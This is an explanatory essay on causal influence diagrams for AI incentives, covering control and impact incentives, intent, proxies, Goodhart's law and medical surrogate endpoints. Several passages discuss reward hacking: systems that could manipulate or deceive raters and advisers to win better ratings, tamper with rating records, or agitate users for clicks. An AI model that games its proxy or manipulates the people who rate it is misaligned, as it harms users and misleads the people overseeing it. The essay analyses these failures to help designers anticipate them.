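The graphical test is to look for a directed path from the action to a utility node that passes through the variable or ends at it. If the variable isn't downstream of the action, a different action would have left it unchanged. If no utility is downstream of the variable, changing it doesn't affect utility. Either way the two expectations are equal, so the test is sound. The proof of completeness uses a model in which the action is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies it, and all others are 0. The only optimal action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting the variable to the value it would have after action 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, so utility falls to 0.

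In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. This decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer can have an instrumental control incentive on both. Illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would gain from preventing it, but putting a lecture online does not affect illness. Illness therefore has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

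People's opinions can easily be on such a path. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a person has to see a system's output before rating it. If the system's objective is a good rating, a path runs from the output through the person's preferences or mood to the rating, even in a single short interaction. One proposed safeguard is a second AI system that advises the person on what rating to give. This leaves the original path in place and adds another through the adviser, so the first system can also gain by deceiving the adviser. The adviser may still make manipulation harder, but the graph can't show this.

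Like the tests for information, this one shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. When d-separation fails, the variables are dependent in almost all models with that graph. Carey thinks it may be possible to prove a similar result for incentives, that they are present in almost all models whose graph allows them, but nobody has yet done so.

### Impact incentives

An agent can also change a variable without gaining anything from the change. Carey gives the example of a recommender that shows persuasive videos because users already prefer to click on them. The videos change users' preferences, but the recommender would have chosen them even if they had no such effect.

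Carey's impact incentive covers such cases by comparing the optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$. Let $X^\pi(\varepsilon)$ be the value of $X$ under policy $\pi$ when the exogenous factors take the values $\varepsilon$. Given a measure of distance $\delta$ and a positive threshold $c$, there is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon))] > c$$

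for some $\varepsilon$. Utility appears in this definition only because it determines which policies are optimal.

In the variant of the recommender, heated posts are optimal whatever the user's mood. Half of all users become agitated only after heated posts, so for each of them agitation rises from 0 to 1 relative to a baseline of plain posts. If the distance is the absolute difference and the threshold is 0.5, there is an impact incentive on agitation. The recommender gains no clicks from these users' agitation.

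A variable passes the graphical test when both it and some utility node are downstream of the action, though they need not be on the same path. If the variable isn't downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which leaves the variable unchanged. When both are downstream, there is a model in which each copies the action, so every optimal policy changes the variable from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

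Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for an impact incentive, but the reverse is not true. *MONA* (2025) provides an example. It proposes training a system so that each action maximises only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action. The paper uses the path test to compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an action can have a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under the new method, an action can have a control incentive only on the next state and on the reward and approval for that step. Later states can still have an impact incentive because the action still affects them.

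Whether an impact incentive exists also depends on the baseline. If the baseline recommender already showed heated posts, the optimal one would have no impact on agitation. As with response incentives, a tie between optimal policies can remove the incentive, but a trained system may still have the impact.

The definition compares what would happen to the same user under two policies, which no experiment can observe directly. If users' reactions to the two kinds of post were independent, switching to heated posts would change the mood of 58 per cent of users instead of 50. Carey suggests comparing the distributions of the variable under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. Here the probability of agitation rises from 0.1 to 0.6 on either account. (How to penalise such changes is a separate question.)

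### Intent

Philosophers have long distinguished what a person does as a means from what merely follows from the act. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case. In a causal graph, the loop adds an arrow from the man's being hit to the survival of the five. The two recommenders differ in the same way, since only one has an arrow from agitation to clicks.

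Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intends an effect by asking whether the agent would still have had reason to prefer its action if that effect had been guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this test to a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

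Carey calls this additive intent and defines a counterpart, subtractive intent. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that the agent chose, $\pi'$ a worse alternative, and $Z$ a set of variables. The two tests are

$$\text{additive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U], \qquad \text{subtractive: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

The additive test gives the worse policy the chosen policy's effects on $Z$, and $Z$ passes if the worse policy then does at least as well as the chosen one. The subtractive test removes those effects from the chosen policy, and $Z$ passes if the chosen policy then no longer does better. The agent intends to influence a variable if the variable belongs to some set $Z$ that passes the test and contains no smaller set that also passes. Without the requirement that no smaller set passes, the neighbour's car could count as intended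 just because it is in the same set as the insurance money.

Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, but they can give different results in a particular model. The table compares five recommenders that all show heated posts because these earn more clicks than plain posts. In each, the probability of agitation is 0.1 after plain posts and 0.6 after heated ones.

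| Effect of agitation on clicks | Heated posts | Heated posts, mood as after plain | Plain posts | Plain posts, mood as after heated | Instrumental control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 (the original case) | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds 5, but heated posts bring 5 clicks of their own instead of 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
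| Adds 5 to heated posts only | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds 5 to plain posts only, and heated posts always get 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 7 | No | Yes | No |
| None (the variant) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | No | No | No |

In the original case, the recommender shows heated posts only because they agitate people, and all three tests give the same result. If heated posts also bring 5 clicks directly, the recommender would choose them even if they had no effect on mood. Agitation then increases clicks but isn't the reason for the choice, so there is an instrumental control incentive without intent.

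If only heated posts benefit from agitation, guaranteeing agitation doesn't improve plain posts' results, so the additive test finds no intent. The subtractive test does detect intent, because heated posts would do worse than plain ones if they didn't agitate people.

The additive test gives an odd result when agitation increases clicks only on plain posts. Heated posts get 6 clicks from calm and agitated users alike, so the recommender gains nothing from the agitation they cause. But plain posts would get 7 clicks if they agitated as many people as heated posts do, so by this test the recommender intends to agitate people. It is hard to see how agitation could be its reason for showing heated posts.

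The result also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one unit to overheads. He chooses a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8, over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. If the only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing the schools would give him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics would give him 4. Only guaranteeing both, for a utility of 9, would give him at least the 8 he has now, so he intends to support both. But if the other programme is an alternative, guaranteeing the five schools would let him switch to it and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. The schools alone then pass the test, and he no longer counts as intending to support the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the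 alternatives, and suggest a natural default such as doing nothing.

Influencing a variable is also different from intending a particular value of it. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the best possible outcome as the intended one. Ward and colleagues object using the example of a recommender that wants people to keep watching, and does best when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it can't influence whether they do. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee an outcome only in particular settings of the exogenous factors. On their account, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect.

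### Beliefs and behaviour

An instrumental control incentive depends on how the world works, whereas intent depends on how the agent believes it works. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example of a man who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The collision leads to the death he wanted in a graph of the real events but not in a graph of his beliefs, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

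This raises a difficulty for simple reinforcement learning systems that learn which actions earn reward but not what those actions do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such systems can still have intentions, because their reward functions amount to attitudes towards outcomes. It adds that if an outcome counts as intended, the necessary steps towards it must count as intended too. But an outsider would have to identify those steps, since the system has no causal model.

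Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by testing behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent behaves optimally after every such intervention, and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better, this test gives the same result as the test based on beliefs.

A definition of intention has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end kept running there even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the far end once it had a coin in front of it, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

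In one trial, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 told a user with symptoms of a heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance sent. The test is less reliable when the intervention also changes something else. In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

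### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only when both are set to 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second. If it has set the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut wherever the agent sets the second, so it has no such incentive.

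When a model has several decisions, an incentive for one of them can exist under all policies for the others, under all optimal policies, under at least one policy, or under at least one optimal policy. To check whether an incentive can be ruled out, the modeller treats every other decision as a chance node and applies the single-decision test. If the test rules out the incentive, it is absent in all four senses. This works for response, instrumental control and impact incentives.

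### Who must handle which variable

These tests, together with the tests for information, sort variables by the role they can play for an agent with a single decision. The role a variable actually plays depends on the numbers in the model, and it can change if the modeller draws the agent differently, as happens with the learning method Q-learning.

| Role | Position in the graph | Example | What an optimal agent does | What the designer must handle |
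|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | A path leads from it to the action once nonrequisite links are gone | A user's preference for sport or news | Adapts its action to it | Whether the agent ought to respond to it, as with race in grade prediction |
| Means | On a path from the action to utility | Agitation, if it adds clicks | Takes account of its effect on utility | Whatever else the designer values about it |
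| Side effect | Downstream of the action, with no path to utility | Agitation, if it doesn't affect clicks | Ignores it | Everything the designer values about it |
| Out of reach | Not downstream of the action, and not tracked | The colour of a user's account | Can neither change it nor make use of it | Anything the designer wants changed, by other means |

An agent takes a variable into account only through the arrows that lead from it to the agent's utility, so a designer can't safely leave every tracked variable and every means to the agent, though the table could suggest otherwise. In the original recommender, agitation has one arrow to clicks and another to the designer's value. Each agitated user is a gain of 5 clicks for the agent but a net loss of 5 for the designer, so the recommender very effectively steers agitation in the wrong direction.

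*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) makes a related distinction between variables that contribute value directly and variables that matter only through their effects. Its procedure for drawing influence diagrams creates value nodes only for direct contributors. The diagram for the recommender's objective has a value node for clicks but not for agitation, which matters there only through its effects. The diagram for the designer's value has value nodes for both, because agitation contributes directly to that value.

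An arrow to the proxy can also help the designer without fully solving the problem. Suppose the recommender chooses whether to attach a small, medium or large picture to a post. The pictures take zero, one and two seconds to load, and would get 4, 7 and 8 clicks if users didn't mind waiting. But each second of waiting loses 2 clicks, so the pictures actually get 4, 5 and 4, and the recommender chooses the medium one. The designer counts each second of a user's time as a further loss of 3 clicks, which makes the pictures worth 4, 2 and −2 to the designer, so the small one is best. The effect of waiting on clicks reduces the delay from two seconds to one, but the designer still has to deal with the remaining second.

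## When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has been correlated with what they value. That correlation may not last once an agent acts to raise the proxy. Whether it lasts depends on which causal arrows produce it, and very different arrows can produce the same correlation.

### Four explanations of one correlation

Suppose a news site wants its readers to understand the news, but can measure only whether they read articles to the end. Half of them do. A survey finds that 80 per cent of those who finish an article understand its subject, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. Finishing is the proxy and understanding is the goal. The correlation has at least four possible explanations:

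- The proxy causes the goal. People learn from what they read, so those who finish learn more.
- The goal causes the proxy. People who already understand a subject find the articles easy and finish them.
- The two share a cause. People who are interested in a subject finish articles about it, and have also learned about it elsewhere.
- Both follow from the site's action. The site has been showing clear and muddled articles at random, and clear ones are easier both to finish and to understand.

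Now suppose the site's recommender makes everyone finish by hiding the exit button until the last line. If finishing causes understanding, 80 per cent of readers will now understand the news. If understanding causes finishing, or interest causes both, the figure stays at 50 per cent, because hiding the button changes neither what people know nor what interests them. Before the change, 80 per cent of those who finished also understood, whichever explanation is true, so the site's records can't show which result to expect.

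If finishing and understanding are both effects of the site's action, the result depends on how the recommender gets people to finish. If it shows everyone clear articles, 80 per cent will understand. But it could instead show two-line summaries, which everyone finishes and few people learn from. The site has never tried summaries, so its records contain nothing about them. Finishing and understanding depend on the site's action through separate functions, so a new action can raise one and lower the other.

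| Why proxy and goal are correlated | What happens to the goal when the agent raises the proxy | Arrow that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the goal | It rises, unless the action also harms it by another route | From the action to the goal, bypassing the proxy |
| The goal causes the proxy | It rises only if the agent works through it | From the action to the proxy, bypassing the goal |
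| They share a cause | It rises only if the agent changes the shared cause | From the action to the shared cause |
| Both follow from the action | It may rise or fall | From the action to the goal |

Ratings are a common case of a goal that causes its proxy. People tend to give good summaries high ratings, but Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, point out that they may also reward a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. An agent can then raise its ratings without writing better summaries. (Tampering with the record of ratings would be a still more direct route.)

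A proxy can be correlated with the goal because the two share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A model trained to predict human ratings may therefore learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

Fokoué (2026) graphs this problem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. In the graph, a response affects surface features such as length and confident tone, which affect the predicted rating. An unobserved factor affects both the predicted rating and the true preference. Raising the predicted rating through surface features therefore does not change the true preference. But the graph has no directed path from the response to the true preference, which implies that even an excellent response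 could not satisfy anyone better. A more realistic graph would include that path. Training could then improve the responses or only their surface features, depending on which change raises the predicted rating more easily.

### A barometer with a button

A learning agent can itself mistake a correlated variable for a cause. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a dog deciding whether to wear a coat on its walk. In each period the air pressure, which the dog can't see, is high or low with equal probability. High pressure tends to produce a high barometer reading and then sunshine, and low pressure a low reading and then rain, with each link holding 90 per cent of the time. The dog earns 8 points for going without a coat in the sun and 4 for wearing one in the rain, and loses 8 if it chooses wrongly. It can also give up a point to wait indoors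 for one period, or to press a button that sets the next barometer reading to high.

After a genuine high reading, the probability of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the probability is only 0.5, so going out without a coat is worth 0 points on average. A dog that waits for a genuine high reading waits one period on average, so it scores about 4.1. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low scores 5.12 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of about 2.1.

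Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem, ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, found the waiting strategy every time and scored 4.15. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, pressed the button every time and scored 2.05. When the pressure was visible, DQN found the best policy in all ten runs. Ashton suggests that DQN failed because its stored experience did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so it mixed genuine high readings with forced ones.

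The dog's reward was the true goal, but the algorithm had learned something false about cause and effect. A recommender whose utility is clicks makes no such mistake when it pursues them, but its designer has wrongly assumed that more clicks will bring more of what the designer values.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* divided the law into four kinds, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed this taxonomy further.

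Causal Goodhart is the kind of Goodhart failure that a graph can reveal. It occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. The first is the proxy itself, as when a teacher alters grades so that they no longer measure learning. The second is a variable between the goal and the proxy, and setting it cuts the connection in the same way. The third is a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Marks on two different tests may then both rise, but each will probably predict the other less well than before.

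Garrabrant recognises causal Goodhart by asking whether the problem disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it. If the news site recruited a quiz team from readers who finish articles of their own accord, 80 per cent of the team would understand the news, whichever explanation of the correlation is right.

Regressional Goodhart arises even when one only selects among options. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the options with the highest proxy values also tend to have large positive errors. Suppose a post's score is its value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. A post that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2. The post with the highest score is still the best choice, because expected value rises with score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest kind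 of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the overestimate.

This reassurance depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose posts are worth between 0 and 10, spread evenly, and the click counter normally shows a post's exact value, but one post in a thousand attracts bots that add anywhere from 100 to 10,000 clicks. The top-scoring post out of ten will usually have no bots and be worth about 9. Selecting from 100,000 posts gives a worse result, because about a hundred will have bots and the winner will be whichever one the bots added the most clicks to, worth only about 5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors cause only a weak form of the problem. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. The graph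 can't show which case applies, because it always has the same two arrows to the proxy, one from the goal and one from the error.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Height helps in basketball, but as Garrabrant notes, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The modeller may have fitted too simple a curve to a limited range of data, or the process itself may change, as when wind is too fast for an instrument to measure accurately. A graph can't show either problem, because an arrow can stand for a function of any shape.

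Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. Publishers who know that a recommender promotes clickable posts might write sensational headlines only for the stories they want to spread. Selecting posts by clicks then serves the publishers' aims. The best-known example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A graph can represent such behaviour only if the modeller includes the other agents' decisions and objectives.

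Manheim and Garrabrant point out that cobra breeding is also a form of causal Goodhart. The breeders found a cause of the measure that had never varied before, so it did not show up in past records. When a designer gives an AI agent a proxy, the designer is in the position of the authorities and the agent is in that of the breeders. The modeller can then see the danger in a diagram with a single agent, but only if the diagram includes the unused cause.

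Garrabrant thought that AI systems would easily avoid causal errors, and could not think of a good example of one. Manheim is more worried about them in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. Designers can limit regressional and extremal errors by making the agent optimise less strongly and by checking results before it moves into unfamiliar territory. Caution is less effective against a wrong causal model, because an agent that tries to keep its impact small will use the same model to estimate that impact. For example, people might kill birds that eat crops without realising that the birds also eat other pests. Ashton's DQN agent is the kind of example Garrabrant could not think of, though in a toy problem that another common algorithm solved.

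### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about is slow or difficult to measure. They may judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the true outcome, as blood pressure might stand in for strokes. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed an influential test of whether a surrogate is adequate. As Buyse and colleagues (2008) summarise it, the treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must affect the true outcome, and the surrogate must "fully capture" the treatment's effect on that outcome. The last condition means that once we know the surrogate's value, knowing whether the patient was treated doesn't help us predict the outcome any better.

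This statistical independence doesn't establish that the treatment's whole effect travels through the surrogate. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, the model behind Prentice's test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose general fitness improves both. Treatment and fitness then both have arrows into the surrogate, so knowing its value makes them dependent, just as a sneeze connected the cat and the cold. A treated patient with an average reading is probably less fit than an untreated patient with the same reading. This difference can make a complete surrogate appear incomplete, or mask an effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate.

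Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that several proposed criteria for surrogates don't guarantee that the treatment helps. A treatment can improve the surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the true outcome, while the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They named this the surrogate paradox.

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele summarized the danger in three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends asking about any prospective surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because of a common cause? Might the people whose surrogate the treatment changes be different from the people whose outcome the surrogate affects?

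A harmful route around the proxy is enough to produce the paradox. Let the designer's value be $V = M - 3S$, where $M$ is the proxy and $S$ is a side effect. If an action raises the proxy by 2 and the side effect by 1, the change in value is

$$\Delta V = 2 - 3 \times 1 = -1.$$

For example, a new style of headline might bring each post two more clicks and one more insulting comment. If the designer counts each click as a gain of 1 and each insulting comment as a loss of 3, the new style lowers the value of each post by 1, although the extra clicks alone would raise it by 2. The new headlines would be worthwhile only if they brought less than one extra insulting comment for every three extra clicks.

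As with the heated posts, a recommender that maximises clicks will choose the new headlines anyway. The proxy covers only part of what the designer values. Neth calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and there are theorems on how much value optimising such a proxy can destroy.

If every post responds in the same way, every post ends up worth less, even though the new headlines never reduce clicks and more clicks never reduce value. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes the medical equivalent, in which a treatment harms some patients although it worsens nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate harms nobody.

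The paradox can also occur when the action affects value only through the proxy. Suppose a site sends notifications to increase the time people spend reading. Heavy users make up 60 per cent of its readers, and the notifications make each of them read for an extra hour, which lowers their wellbeing by 1. The other 40 per cent are light users, who ignore the notifications, although an extra hour would raise their wellbeing by 4.

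- Notifications raise average reading time by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 hours.
- Making everyone read for an extra hour would raise average wellbeing by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.
- Notifications lower average wellbeing by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Both steps are beneficial on average, but they apply to different people. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders, and here the confounder is the type of user. A graph with only notifications, reading time and wellbeing does not show that two average benefits may fail to produce an overall benefit. A modeller can see this possibility by adding the type of user, with arrows to reading time and wellbeing.

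### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart are at greater risk of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

The trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Each patient first took one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomly assigned only these 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired improvement in the surrogate.

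After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

Because the investigators assigned the drugs at random, the excess deaths show that some causal path led from the drugs to death. A shared cause alone can't explain them. If damaged heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the deaths, and the drugs only suppressed the beats, treatment would not have changed the death rate. Either the drugs harmed patients by another route, or suppressing the beats was itself dangerous. The death counts don't distinguish these explanations, and the investigators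 did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths.

The result is also limited to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A drug that is dangerous after a heart attack may have a different balance of benefits and harms in someone who has never had one. So evidence that a surrogate fails can be as hard to transfer between populations as evidence that it works.

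### When raising the proxy is sure to help

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. Let $M_0$ and $V_0$ be the proxy and the value without the action, and let $M_1$ and $V_1$ be the same quantities with it.

- Higher proxy levels go with higher value: $\Pr(V_a > v \mid M_a = m)$ increases with $m$, both with the action and without it.
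- The action shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards: $\Pr(M_1 > m) \geq \Pr(M_0 > m)$ for every $m$.
- At any given proxy level, value is at least as high with the action as without it: $\Pr(V_1 > v \mid M_1 = m) \geq \Pr(V_0 > v \mid M_0 = m)$.

To see why these are enough, let $f_a(m)$ be the average value among cases with proxy level $m$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_1] = \sum_m f_1(m)\Pr(M_1 = m) \geq \sum_m f_0(m)\Pr(M_1 = m) \geq \sum_m f_0(m)\Pr(M_0 = m) = \mathbb{E}[V_0].$$

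The first inequality holds because, at every proxy level, value is at least as high with the action as without it. The second holds because $f_0$ increases with the proxy, so shifting cases to higher levels can't lower the average.

The new headlines fail the comparison at a given proxy level, because a post with the same number of clicks has one more insulting comment under the new style and so is worth 3 less. For the heart drugs, the suppressed beats and the known risk factor suggested that the other two conditions held. If they did, the drugs must have failed this comparison too. But checking this would have required counting deaths among treated patients, which a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed data.

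The requirement about the whole distribution is also stricter than it may appear, because an agent normally maximises the average. Suppose actions affect value only through clicks, but the designer values only the first five clicks on each post. A reliable post always gets 5 clicks and is worth 5. A risky post gets 0 or 12 clicks with equal probability, so it averages 6 clicks but is worth only 2.5 on average. An agent that maximises average clicks chooses the risky post, even though there are no side effects or hidden causes.

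*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) emphasises that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the new headlines brought only half an insulting comment per post, they would still fail the comparison at a given proxy level, but value would rise by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A more serious limitation is that meeting the conditions in one study protects the next study only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which *Resilience Measures* describes as unlikely.

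Statisticians have therefore begun to estimate the risk instead of trying to rule it out. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses earlier studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new study. It applies the method to 26 schizophrenia studies in which one symptom scale stands in for another. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) tests whether a surrogate stays aligned with the treatment's effect on individuals when the data differ from the original data within a specified range.

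An optimising agent needs a stronger guarantee about its proxy than a single new trial does, because it compares many actions, possibly including some that nobody has tried, and picks the one that raises the proxy most. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that a surrogate should be judged by whether improving it keeps improving the target as optimisation increases, and that a correlation between the two doesn't establish this.

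An agent that ranks actions by their expected proxy will rank them exactly as the designer would if every directed path from the action to the designer's value passes through the proxy, no unmodelled factor affects both the proxy and the value, and each additional unit of the proxy adds the same positive amount to expected value. Under these assumptions, an action with a higher expected proxy always has a higher expected value. The designer can check the paths on a graph, but has to use knowledge of the environment to justify assuming that there are no hidden factors, and has to measure value itself to establish the constant rate.

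## What happens to outcomes the proxy leaves out

An agent that maximises a proxy has no reason to protect or damage an outcome that doesn't affect the proxy. It still harms that outcome when the two compete for something limited, such as money, time or space on a page, because whatever the agent uses for the proxy is unavailable for everything else.

### Two goods and ten units

Suppose an agent divides ten units of a resource between two goods, giving $x$ units to one that the designer can measure and $y$ units to one that the designer can't. The designer's value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit given to a good adds less value than the one before. The proxy is $\sqrt{x}$.

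| Units to $x$ | Units to $y$ | Proxy | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split gives the highest value, 4.47. An agent that maximises the proxy puts everything into $x$, which gives a value of 3.16. If the agent starts with one unit in $x$ and gradually moves the rest there, the value rises at first and then falls, so a designer who checks only the early results will think the proxy works.

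Now suppose the goods have separate supplies, with up to ten units of $x$ and five of $y$. Raising $x$ to ten takes nothing from $y$, and value is $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{5} = 5.40$. The agent is indifferent to $y$, so it might still waste some, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

Both cases can have the same causal influence diagram, with arrows from the action to both goods, from $x$ to the agent's utility, and from both goods to the designer's value. The budget appears only in the available actions and the functions. The diagram shows that $y$ is a side effect, but a designer also has to know whether the resources that sustain $y$ could be used to raise $x$.

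Competition does less damage if the proxy depends on some of the other good. If every three units of $x$ require one unit of $y$ to support them, the agent will choose 7.5 units of $x$ and 2.5 of $y$, for a value of 4.32. The agent preserves as much $y$ as the proxy requires because $y$ is a means to the proxy.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends this reasoning to any number of goods. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$. The designer's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. A state is possible only if no attribute is below its lower bound $b_i$ and $C(s) \leq 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is also continuous and increases with every attribute. The proxy depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and increases with each of them.

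The agent changes the world gradually, from one possible state to another. The designer can't predict the sequence of states, but knows that the agent will eventually raise the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the page. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

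Suppose the proxy measures revenue and engagement quality, which start at 1 each, and leaves out diversity and well-being, which start at 7 each. None of the four can fall below 0, and utility is their sum, which starts at 16. If the recommender raises both measured attributes together at the expense of the other two, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the measured attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach 0.

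Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly, which would reduce the cost $C$ and leave room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the agent would not have settled.

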